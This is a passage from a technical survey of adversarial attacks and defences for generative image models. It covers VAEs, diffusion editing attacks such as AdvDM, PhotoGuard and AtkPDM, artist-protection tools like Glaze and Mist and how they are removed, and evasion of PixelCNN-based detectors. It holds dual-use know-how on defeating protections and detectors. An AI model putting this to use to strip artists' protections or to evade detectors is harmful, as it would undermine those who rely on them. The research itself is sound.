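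$$\log p(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \text{ELBO}(x) - \frac{2\,\delta\cdot(x - \bar{x}) + \|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Consider a house-number image with the average latent-attack change of 2.80, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 and an ordinary reconstruction error of 0.1 per dimension. The right-hand side is only 0.18 bits per dimension below the original bound if the perturbation is unrelated to the reconstruction error, and 0.91 below it in the worst case.

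Suppose instead that the fooled encoder sends the attacked image to the target's code, and the decoded picture differs from the attacked image by a root-mean-square of 0.3. The reconstruction term then falls by 5.8 bits per dimension. If the KL penalty stays about the same, the gap between the log-density and its lower bound must be at least 4.9 bits per dimension, so most of the apparent loss of likelihood comes from the encoder's failure to find a good code.

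This depends on the decoder's noise. When $\sigma$ is 0.02, the term $\|\delta\|_2^2/2\sigma^2$ alone is 4.6 bits per dimension, so the formula no longer rules out a large fall in the density itself. The decoder's noise has the same role as the training noise had for TarFlow, and a VAE with very little of it could have the thin directions that make flows fragile.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* uses "likelihood degradation" to mean the fall in the likelihood of the *original* image given the attacked code. This measures damage to the reconstruction, not the density of the attacked image. That density is better estimated by averaging over codes near the original image's code, because the codes the encoder gives for the attacked image are in the wrong place and would tend to make the estimate too low.

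Whether an attack lowers the photograph's likelihood or only fools the encoder matters less for a detector that thresholds the lower bound on likelihood, since it rejects the photograph either way. But fooling the encoder can only cause false rejections, because it cannot raise the bound above the likelihood. If an attacked out-of-distribution image passes the threshold, the model does assign it a high likelihood.

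### Correcting the code by sampling

A detector or compressor that receives an attacked image does not have the original, but it can look for a better code. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, start from the encoder's code and then sample from the true posterior of the attacked image, which is proportional to $p(x' \mid z)\,p(z)$. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method treats the code as a ball on a surface whose height is

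$$U(z) = -\log p(x' \mid z) - \log p(z)$$

Each sampling step gives the latent code a random push, follows its path for a short time, and accepts or rejects the resulting code. Over many steps, the sampler spends most of its time among codes that explain the image well. This method does not require retraining the VAE.

Their theorem limits the distance between the corrected codes for the attacked image and the encoder's codes for the original. They measure it by total variation (TV), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap:

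$$\text{TV} \;\le\; \text{TV}_{\text{chain}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}(x)} + o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big)$$

The first term shrinks as the sampler runs longer. The second contains the gap in the variational bound for the original image, and the last covers the change in the true posterior, which is negligible for very small perturbations. The guarantee is weak. Once the gap reaches 2 nats, or 0.004 bits per dimension on a handwritten digit, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the theorem rules nothing out. The experiments also use changes of 0.1 and 0.2 per pixel value, which are not very small. The theorem is more useful for explaining why sampling could help.

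The results at 0.1 are below, with the plain VAE's figure before each arrow and the figure with sampling after it. Similarity is measured between the reconstructions of the original and attacked images, using a multi-scale version of SSIM. The accuracy columns show how well a classifier performs on the latent codes. For the coloured digits, its task is to name the digit.

| Dataset | Similarity | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
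|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.08 → 0.25 | 0.90 → 0.76 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.78 → 0.56 |
| coloured MNIST | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.04 → 0.16 | 1.00 → 0.42 |

Reconstructions improve everywhere, and greatly on the coloured digits, but the classifier remains easy to fool. Kuzina and colleagues claim that the method does not reduce performance on unattacked images. Reconstruction error on these images does fall, but the classifier performs worse, probably because it learned from the encoder's average codes and the sampler moves away from them.

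These results support the view that the attack mainly fools the encoder. The sampler is given only the attacked image, and the codes it finds must explain that image well, yet they often decode to something close to the original. In a more direct test on 500 attacked digits, Kuzina and colleagues found that the codes explained the original image better after sampling, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.029).

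Sampling is slow. On a plain VAE, 500 steps increase the time per digit from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds. On NVAE, a large model with many layers of latent codes, the time per face increases from 0.4 to 32 seconds.

Kuzina and colleagues assume that the attacker has the encoder but not the decoder, and doesn't know about the defence. Neither assumption is safe in the compression scenario, where the attacker has the whole VAE, so they also tried an adaptive attack that includes the sampler in the objective. In this attack, small perturbations changed the reconstruction no more than they changed the input. Larger ones began to change the digit in the input itself, turning a 4 into a 0 in one case and into a 9 in another.

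This is what one would expect if the sampler had repaired the encoder, because the attacker would then have to change what the image shows. But the sampler also takes a different random path every time, which makes the attacker's gradients noisy. That noise could also explain why the attack fails at small sizes, and a better attack might average it out. Kuzina and colleagues used only PGD and acknowledge that stronger adaptive methods exist.

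### Robust encoders

A different approach is to train an encoder that is harder to fool. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) found that a VAE trained in the ordinary way does not necessarily encode typical samples from its own decoder correctly. The paper's solution was to train the encoder to be consistent with the decoder on such samples, which also made its codes less sensitive to attacks.

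On coloured digits attacked at 0.1, their method keeps an accuracy of 0.88, while Kuzina and colleagues reach 0.16 by sampling. But its reported reconstruction error is 1,372, compared with 206. Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the published error figures, and the two implementations may differ, so it is unclear how much reconstruction quality the method loses in exchange for this robustness.

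Theory gives some idea of what a robust encoder needs. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding* derives a margin $R$, a size of perturbation below which the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of the usual one. For small perturbations,

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(P)}{\|J(x)\|_F}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the standard deviations of the encoder's noise, $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the average code with respect to the pixels, and $P$ is the probability that the encoder's noise alone leaves the reconstruction within $r$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations. With a smallest $\sigma_i$ of 0.1, a $P$ of 0.975 and a $J$ of size 0.5, the margin is 0.1 × 1.96/0.5, or 0.39. More noise increases the margin at first because it hides small shifts in the code. Too much noise spoils the reconstruction even without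 an attack, which lowers $P$, and the margin falls to zero when $P$ reaches 0.5.

The β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty in the bound by a number β greater than 1, which makes the codes noisier and the encoder less steep. Both changes help robustness, and the paper finds larger margins as β grows. However, a larger β also lowers the likelihood the model assigns to genuine images, as adversarial training does for flows. In the experiments of Kuzina and colleagues on MNIST, the negative log-likelihood rises from 88.3 nats at β = 1 to 100.6 at β = 5 and 126.8 at β = 10.

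*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts et al., 2019) uses a more selective penalty, taken from the β-TCVAE, a model introduced in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). The β-TCVAE keeps the whole KL penalty but gives extra weight only to the part that measures statistical dependence between the entries of the code. Willetts and colleagues report that this makes VAEs more robust, especially those with several layers of latent codes. Kuzina and colleagues saw no consistent benefit with a single layer. At 0.1, the similarity was 0.70 on MNIST with or without the penalty, and on Fashion MNIST it fell from 0.59 to 0.52 when the penalty was used.

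### Certificates

All these defences could fail against a better attack. The margin above is no exception, because it is an approximation and depends on quantities that can only be measured after training. Barrett and colleagues instead fix limits on the networks in advance. They require that the decoder stretch distances by at most a factor $a$ and the encoder's average code by at most $b$, and they give the encoder's noise a fixed vector of standard deviations $\sigma$. Every image then satisfies their criterion, that the reconstruction moves by no more than $r$ with probability above $\pi$, for all perturbations smaller than

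$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\pi)\,\frac{r^2}{a^2} - 4\,\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

They also derive a second limit from a different inequality and use the larger of the two. The formula follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average. A shift $\delta$ moves the average code by at most $b\|\delta\|$, the noise adds some spread, and the decoder magnifies the total by at most $a$.

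With $a = b = 1$, $r = 4$, noise of length 0.5 and $\pi = 0.5$, the certified size is 2.6. Requiring 90% probability reduces it to 0.8. With $a = b = 5$, the expression under the root is negative, so this formula gives no certificate.

The product of the stretching factors, $ab$, must be at least about 1, because a VAE that reproduces two different images faithfully has to keep their reconstructions as far apart as the images. The certificate therefore cannot guarantee that the reconstruction moves less than the perturbation. It also concerns pixel distances, and at an ℓ2 size of 3, which Barrett and colleagues use in their illustration, an attacker could come close to turning one digit into another.

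A stable reconstruction also gives the likelihood score some protection. In the house-number example, if the reconstruction moves by at most 4, the reconstruction term can fall by at most 2.9 bits per dimension, about half the fall of 5.8 caused by the fooled encoder. The KL penalty could still grow, and a fall of 2.9 would be enough for many detectors to reject the image. To protect the score rather than the reconstruction, a defender would do better to certify the variational bound, as *Provably robust deep generative models* does.

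## Attacks on diffusion models

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion encode an image into a shorter code, add and remove noise there, and decode the result. Their encoder is much like a VAE's, and an attacker can fool it in much the same way. Pixel-space diffusion models have no encoder and work on the pixel values directly. Liang and colleagues define an adversarial example as the image within the budget that has the lowest density, and they derive their attack, AdvDM, from this definition. The derivation applies to both kinds of model, but they tested the attack on latent ones.

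### From the density to the training loss

A diffusion model's density at a changed image $x'$ is an integral over every sequence of increasingly noisy images $x_{1:T}$ that could go with it, and nobody can compute that integral. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x_{1:T} \mid x')$, the fixed process that adds the noise, turns it into an average over random noisings:

$$p_\theta(x') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x', x_{1:T})}{q(x_{1:T} \mid x')}\right]$$

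Instead of lowering this average, Liang and colleagues raise the average of the negative logarithm of the same ratio. That is the variational bound, with its sign reversed, on which developers train diffusion models. In practice it becomes the error of a network $\epsilon_\theta$ that receives a noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the noise $\eta$ in it:

$$L(x') = \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \eta\|_2^2, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

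The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. In a latent model, the encoder's code replaces $x'$.

AdvDM is essentially PGD on this loss, with fresh noise at every step:

1. Encode the current image, draw a random noise level and random noise, and mix the noise into the code.
2. Run the network and measure its error in predicting the noise.
3. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels, back through the network and the encoder.
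4. Shift each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error.
5. Clip the total change to the budget $\epsilon$.

The main experiments use 40 steps with $\alpha$ = 1/255 and $\epsilon$ = 8/255, which takes about 6 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card.

The algorithm in the main text leaves out the clipping. As written, it could move a pixel value by 40 levels in 40 steps, five times the stated budget, and in 1,000 steps it could replace the whole image. The implementation in the appendix does clip, so the published results presumably stay within the budget, but anyone who implements the version in the main text will get a stronger and more visible attack than the one in the experiments.

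### Gaps between the loss and the likelihood

As with a VAE, the bound on the negative log-likelihood can rise without the likelihood falling. Liang and colleagues state this bound in their background section, but their derivation then equates minimising an average density with maximising an average negative logarithm, and these problems can have different solutions. Suppose only two noisings are possible, equally likely, and the ratio inside the average is 1 for both. The density is then 1 and the bound is 0. A perturbation that changes the ratios to 2.2 and 0.0001 raises the density to 1.1, but it also raises the bound to 4.2 nats. An attacker watching only the loss would think that the image had become much less probable.

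AdvDM also weights the errors at all noise levels equally, which is wrong for a likelihood. "Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models" explains that the prediction error bounds the negative log-likelihood only if the errors at different noise levels receive particular weights. Adding those weights to AdvDM would change nothing, because each step keeps only the sign of a gradient computed at one noise level, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign. To favour some noise levels, the attacker would have to sample them more often.

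In a latent diffusion model, the loss is computed on the latent code rather than the image, so a higher loss may only mean that the encoder produced a bad code, as in a VAE.

The most telling evidence comes from reversing the attack so that it lowers the loss. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) compares this version of AdvDM with other ways of protecting 400 pictures against editing. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the edited pictures and the originals' collection, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. A higher FID means worse edits.

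| Attack | What it does | FID of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 166 |
| AdvDM | raises the training loss | 297 |
| AdvDM reversed | lowers the training loss | 221 |
| PhotoGuard | moves the code towards a target's code | 375 |

A ruined edit is poor evidence that an attack has lowered any density. The reversed attack lowers the loss, which raises the lower bound on the code's density and should, if anything, make the code more probable, yet the edits still get clearly worse. PhotoGuard, which does not use the loss, damages edits the most.

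### How much damage AdvDM does

AdvDM works well at spoiling imitations. Liang and colleagues varied the perturbation budget on 100 photographs of aeroplanes from the LSUN dataset and generated 1,000 imitations by textual inversion. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of genuine ones, and recall is the share of genuine pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

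| Budget (levels out of 255) | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 54.0 | 0.659 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 0.295 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 116.8 | 0.090 | 0.342 |
| 8 | 186.1 | 0.037 | 0.464 |
| 16 | 217.1 | 0.015 | 0.569 |
| 32 | 240.3 | 0.001 | 0.801 |

At 2 levels, the attack barely changes the FID but cuts precision by more than half. Some of this could be chance, since another table in the same paper gives different unattacked figures (an FID of 55.2 and a precision of 0.547) for what seems to be the same experiment. The fall in precision is too large to be chance, but it may not be specific to AdvDM. A perturbation of 8 levels designed to fool an image classifier also lowered precision, to 0.306, with an FID of 56.9. Since precision seems to fall with almost any adversarial texture, the first convincing evidence of damage in the table is at 4 levels.

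Recall rises here with every increase in the budget, although Liang and colleagues describe it as varying unpredictably. One would expect this rise if the generated pictures became more chaotic and scattered over a wider range.

More steps make the attack stronger. At 8 levels, the FID rose from 122.9 with 10 steps to 211.9 with 1,000 steps, which took nearly three minutes per picture. Although the paper describes the attack as Monte Carlo, a version that did not resample the noise at each step still reached 164.4.

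They also tried attacking the encoder alone, by pushing the code as far as possible from its original position:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x)\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder. This attack never runs the diffusion process, but it reached an FID of 175.3 and a precision of 0.023, compared with 186.1 and 0.037 for AdvDM. An attacker can therefore get most of the measured effect without attacking a diffusion model. However, these scores don't measure everything the diffusion loss adds. Liang and colleagues inspected the images and found that the encoder attack mostly put noise in the background, while AdvDM distorted the shape and colour of the aeroplanes.

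### The encoder as the weak point

PhotoGuard, which *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) introduced, offers a choice between attacking the encoder and attacking the whole editing process. Writing $f$ for that process, with its text prompt, the two objectives are

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

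The target can be a plain grey image. With the encoder attack, the editing model loses the content of the photograph but still follows the prompt. For example, editing a protected photograph of two men with the prompt "Two men in a wedding" still produces two men in wedding suits, with visible artifacts. The attack on the whole process also tries to cancel the prompt's effect. It needs so much memory that PhotoGuard computes gradients through only a few of the denoising steps.

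Later attacks found cheaper routes, and these say a good deal about where the weakness lies. The attack in *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) uses only the encoder, 3.39% of the model's parameters, and still disrupts editing. Another shortcut, score distillation, keeps the network's prediction error but leaves out the derivative of the network:

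$$\nabla_x L_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\left[\lambda(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \eta\big)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\right]$$

The remaining derivative describes how the noisy code $z_t$ changes with the pixels, which the encoder determines. Differentiating the denoising network as well, as AdvDM does, made almost no difference in Xue and Chen's editing test, where AdvDM reached an FID of 297 and this version reached 299.

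Pixel-space models allow a more direct test because they have no encoder to attack. Xue and Chen applied the same training-loss attack to three latent models and three pixel-space models. They then edited each image with SDEdit, which partly noises an image and then uses the model to denoise it. The table gives the FID of the edited images.

| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
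|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | codes | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The fairest comparison is between DiT and Guided Diffusion, which were both trained on ImageNet. DiT starts with a higher FID and still gets much worse, so a poor starting score doesn't explain why Guided Diffusion shows less damage. DiT is a transformer, but Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net and is just as easy to attack, so the type of network doesn't explain the pattern either. The two versions of Stable Diffusion have the same structure and nearly identical results, so they should probably count as one model.

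At 16 levels, the pixel-space edits do change a little. Their structural similarity to the original pictures falls from 0.66 to 0.57 for Guided Diffusion, which could mean only that some of the perturbation survives the editing. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's attack on the whole process and an improved targeted attack, but neither succeeded in pixel space.

They attribute the difference to the encoder, citing a measurement in which the code changed by up to ten times as much as the pixels. But codes and pixels are on different scales. If the entries of a typical code were also ten times as large as pixel values, the relative change would be no greater in the code. The strength of the encoder-only attacks is better evidence for the explanation.

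They also argue that random noise masks the perturbation in a pixel-space model, whose denoiser has learned to handle noise of every strength. Masking alone cannot explain the robustness, because the noisy image still contains the perturbation. If the editor mixes image and noise in equal parts, with pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, a change of 8 levels is 0.063 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the change is undetectable at any single pixel. But a 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values, and a test built around the attacker's pattern could detect it at about 28 standard deviations. The robustness must therefore come from how the trained network processes the perturbation.

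### A stronger attack in pixel space

The published reply is an attack called AtkPDM. Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, agree that raising the training loss does little to pixel-space models, and change the objective. Their attack adds noise to the original and the attacked image, runs the denoising network on both, and pushes apart the features in its middle layers. It summarises each set of features by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ and maximises the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two:

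$$W_2^2 = \|\mu - \mu'\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2\big(\Sigma'^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma'^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the average features move, and the second when their spread changes. To keep the picture recognisable, Shih and colleagues limit a similar distance in the features of a separate, pretrained classifier. A second version, AtkPDM+, also changes the image through the latent code of a VAE. This VAE comes from Stable Diffusion, is unrelated to the model under attack, and is used only to make the changes look more natural.

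The project's manuscript, *Evasion Attacks on Pixel Domain Diffusion Models*, reports results for three models that generate churches, cats and faces, with 30 images for each. Both columns list LPIPS distances. A good attack has a low distance for the image and a high one for the edit.

| Model | Attack | Attacked image compared with original | Edit compared with ordinary edit |
|---|---|---|---|
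| churches | training loss raised | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| churches | AtkPDM | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| churches | AtkPDM+ | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| cats | training loss raised | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| cats | AtkPDM | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| cats | AtkPDM+ | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| faces | training loss raised | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| faces | AtkPDM | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| faces | AtkPDM+ | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Raising the training loss badly damages the input but leaves the edit almost unchanged. The new objective, feature distance, changes the edit much more and damages the input less, although AtkPDM+ is fairly weak on cats. In a further experiment on churches, with the same VAE and the same kind of limit, both objectives changed the image by 0.13, but the training loss changed the edit by only 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the feature distance. So part of the robustness that Xue and Chen found comes from a poor choice of attack objective.

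The two papers contradict each other less than their titles do. Xue and Chen used ℓ∞ budgets of up to 16/255, while Shih and colleagues set no such budget. The pixel errors Shih and colleagues report would correspond to an average change of about 9 or 10 levels, which exceeds the 8 levels that a budget of 8/255 allows for any value. But those errors are hard to trust, because they barely vary between attacked images whose structural similarity to the original ranges from 0.25 to 0.83. In their presentation, Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel-space denoising resists "pixel-level" perturbations but is susceptible to "perceptual-level" ones. This conclusion is much narrower than the claim that pixels are no barrier, and it does not contradict the result at 8/255.

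The attack also transfers between models. Images made against the church model changed a bedroom model's edits by 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the church model itself. The manuscript also reports that cropping and resizing an attacked picture raises the edit's distance to 0.42. This makes the attack look stronger, but cropping alone would make two edits less alike.

### Pixel-space robustness and the density

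Liang and colleagues, Xue and Chen, and Shih and colleagues measure edits and imitations, and none of them report the likelihood of an attacked image. Glow's likelihoods are not robust, and the pixel-space results give little reason to think that those of pixel-space diffusion models are.

The limit derived for TarFlow's training noise implies that, with noise of 32 levels, a change of 8 levels lowers the true log-density of the noisy images by at most about 0.4 bits per dimension. Any larger fall in the density of the clean image has to come from noise levels below 32.

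AdvDM rarely samples low noise levels. In a common schedule for pixel-space models, the variance of the noise added at each of 1,000 steps rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, and only about 7% of the steps have noise weaker than 32 pixel levels relative to the image. An attack that draws 40 steps at random will therefore include about three of these. SDEdit also normally starts from much stronger noise. Both the attack and the editing test therefore concentrate on noise levels where a small perturbation can hardly affect the density, so a pixel-space model could pass every editing test even if its likelihood score were as fragile as a flow's.

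An experimenter could measure this directly, because the probability-flow equation gives an estimated likelihood for any image. The experiment would use a pixel-space model to score untouched photographs, attacked ones, and copies with the perturbation flipped. Using small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, would reduce the computation needed. The experiment should also include an attack on the likelihood estimate itself, because an attack on the training loss might fail for the reasons above.

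### Protecting artists' work

An artist can stop imitation with any perturbation that reliably spoils the output, whether or not it lowers the likelihood, as long as the artist still finds the picture fit to publish. Developers of protection tools have therefore shifted from targeting the density to using whatever damages Stable Diffusion most.

Mist, a successor to AdvDM by two of the same researchers, adds an encoder term to the training loss:

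$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L(x+\delta) - \lambda\,\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(y)\|_2^2$$

The target $y$ is a repeating pattern, which Mist's developers found strengthens the attack. In Xue and Chen's editing test, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, Mist reached an FID of 372 and PhotoGuard's encoder attack reached 375, so the training loss did not measurably strengthen the attack in that test.

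Glaze, from the University of Chicago, is the best-known tool of this kind and aims to stop models from copying an artist's style. Its code is not public. Xue and Chen describe it as an encoder attack like PhotoGuard's. *DIA* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs from editing, instead describes it as using an off-the-shelf feature extractor in place of the target model's encoder. If the second description is right, Glaze depends on its perturbations transferring from that extractor to the target model's encoder.

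Attacks can transfer to other models to some extent. Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM on scenario.gg, a commercial service whose models they could not inspect, and the imitations still had chaotic textures, though weaker ones than with a model they had access to. But there is no obvious reason for a protection that works through the encoder to affect a pixel-space model. With perturbations of 8/255, Guided Diffusion, which works in pixel space, edited attacked images as well as clean ones.

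### Durability

Early tests suggested that an imitator would struggle to remove the protection. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tried several cleaning methods and reported that none fully restored the imitations. One method also damaged unprotected pictures, so it was a weak test of the perturbation.

In stronger tests, however, Xue and Chen report that the protections they tried, including Mist and Glaze, can be removed. For pictures protected with AdvDM at 16/255, removal lowered the FID of the edits from 297 to 161, slightly better than the 166 for pictures that were never protected. On average, no protective effect remained, though a few pictures may have kept some protection.

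In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested the tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in a user study of imitations. They concluded that artists cannot rely on any of them. Human judgement is the right test here because an artist loses work when customers accept an imitation, whatever its FID.

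The developers of Glaze replied that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, that the attack's effect varies greatly between styles and artists, and that no single test can measure it. They first tested the removal method with their own implementation, then added results from the code that Hönig and colleagues shared, and acknowledged that this code produced better pictures. Their point about variation is fair, but artists have no easy way to tell in advance whether their own style is still hard to imitate.

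A better version of Glaze doesn't solve the main problem Hönig and colleagues identify, which is that artists must act before imitators do. Artists can't update the protection on copies that people have already saved, while imitators can wait for better tools. Imitators can also retry. If a protection spoils 80% of imitations, independently each time, someone who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one usable picture. A protection with a good average success rate can therefore still fail most of the people who rely on it.

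Users have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade, a related tool meant to corrupt the training of models that use artists' pictures without permission, almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. The university also reports that an international team found critical weaknesses in both tools and concluded that neither can reliably stop models from training on artists' work. This team is separate from Hönig and colleagues, which makes it harder to blame the failures on one removal method or one version of the software.

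Researchers have continued to develop new protections regardless. *DIA* argues that AdvDM and PhotoGuard disrupt editing only weakly because their objectives do not match the sequence of denoising steps an editor runs, and it attacks that sequence directly. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), DCT-Shield places its perturbation in the frequency components that JPEG uses, so that more of it survives compression. The survey also covers methods aimed at newer editors. DeContext weakens the attention layers through which a transformer-based editor uses the source image, and Flux-Guard protects faces against flow-matching editors like FLUX.

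These methods address the complaint that older tools target an outdated model, but a protected picture can still be in circulation after the models it was protected against have been replaced. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies this mismatch between the protector's model and the editor's. It tests six protections, including AdvDM and PhotoGuard, and presents ways to break them. It also notes that most existing protections target Stable Diffusion 1.5. As of 2026, an artist can reasonably expect a protective perturbation to inconvenience a casual imitator who uses a familiar model and does not alter the file, but there is no good evidence that it will stop someone who is prepared to remove it.

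## Attacks on likelihood-based detectors

Engineers use likelihood-based detectors for two tasks. Attack detection means rejecting images that have been perturbed to fool a classifier. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means rejecting images unlike the training data, whether or not they have been perturbed. The two tasks can require opposite decisions about the same image. If the training data includes frogs, an attack detector should reject an adversarially perturbed photograph of a frog, but a robust OOD detector should accept it because it still shows a frog. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) criticises earlier OOD detectors for treating such images as OOD, which causes false alarms.

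### Detecting attacked images by their likelihood

Likelihood-based detectors rely on the idea that a classifier makes mistakes on images unlike its training data, and that an attacker has to make an image unlike that data to fool it. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested this by training a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and using it to score images after five kinds of perturbation, which changed pixel values by up to 8 levels. The perturbed images had systematically lower likelihoods, although the PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks.

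Their detector turns the likelihood into a p-value. It counts the number $T$ of training images, out of $N$, whose likelihood is no higher than that of the new image, and computes

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With 50,000 training images, an image less probable than all of them gets a p-value of 1/50,001. An operator who rejects every image with a p-value below 0.01 should lose about 1% of genuine images. An image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1, so this test never rejects an image because its likelihood is too high. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PixelCNN is sensitive mainly to perturbations that lower its probabilities.

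One of the five perturbations was random noise, which reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87% but clearly lowered the likelihoods. So the detector responds to unnatural texture in general, and it would miss an attack that fools the classifier without leaving such texture.

### Adding the likelihood to the attack

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the attacker access to the density model as well as the classifier. Let $m_j(x')$ be the classifier's raw score for class $j$, $y$ the correct class, and $\ell(x')$ the negative log-likelihood under PixelCNN. The adaptive attacker solves

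$$\min_{x'}\; \Big[m_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} m_j(x')\Big] + \lambda\,\ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The bracketed term is negative once the classifier scores a wrong class above the correct one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker prioritises giving the input a high likelihood, and ordinary PGD can optimise the sum.

Their PixelCNN averages 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, and a threshold of 4.68 rejects 1% of them. At a perturbation budget of 8 levels, that threshold rejected 99.7% of images from an attack that ignored the detector and 0% of images from the joint attack. The PixelCNN assigned the jointly attacked images a higher likelihood than the originals.

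The second requirement did little to hinder the attacker. The likelihoods went up, so the attacker didn't need the slack in the detector's threshold. That slack lets an average photograph get worse by 1.66 bits per dimension, or about 5,100 bits in total, before the detector rejects it.

The number of pixel values explains more of why a joint attack can succeed. If the gradients for fooling the classifier and satisfying the density model are unrelated, they agree in sign on about half of the 3,072 values. An attacker who changes only those values helps both objectives at once and gets about half the full linear effect on each. Half the effect of 8 levels is plenty, since an iterative attack with a budget of 2 levels cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 10% in the experiments of Song and colleagues. Unrelated gradients therefore favour the attacker, although Song and colleagues had argued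 that they would make a joint attack hard to find, and expected them because the two models were trained separately. The attack would fail only if the two gradients opposed each other at nearly every pixel value.

Genuine photographs contain grain and other unpredictable detail. Smoothing some of it away raises the likelihood, as density-raising attacks on flows do by smoothing away noise. An attacker can therefore offset the drop in likelihood from a misleading texture by removing some natural texture.

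A two-sided typicality test would reject some images whose likelihood had become suspiciously high, but the attacker could respond by replacing $\ell(x')$ with $|\ell(x') - H|$, where $H$ is the average for genuine images. Reaching an ordinary score should be even easier than reaching the best one.

### Purifying images before classification

PixelDefend, the main defence of Song and colleagues, repairs suspicious images instead of rejecting them. Its goal is to find the most probable image within 16 levels of the input, but nobody can compute that exactly. PixelDefend therefore goes through the pixel values in order and sets each to the value within the permitted range to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

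At 8 levels, this raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. Combined with a classifier trained on FGSM examples, it reached about 70%, compared with 32% for the best alternative.

Most of these attacks did not differentiate through the purifier. Song and colleagues tried to differentiate the whole procedure, but its thousands of steps left almost no gradient, and the attacked images were identical to the originals. Ten hours of computing on 100 images produced no successful attack. Song and colleagues took this as evidence that such attacks were hard to find, and invited others to try.

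Uesato and colleagues avoided the gradient problem with SPSA, a method that needs only the output of the defended classifier. Writing $F$ for the attacker's objective, each step picks a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, tries a small move of size $h$ in both directions, and estimates the gradient as

$$g = \frac{F(x'+hv) - F(x'-hv)}{2h}\,v$$

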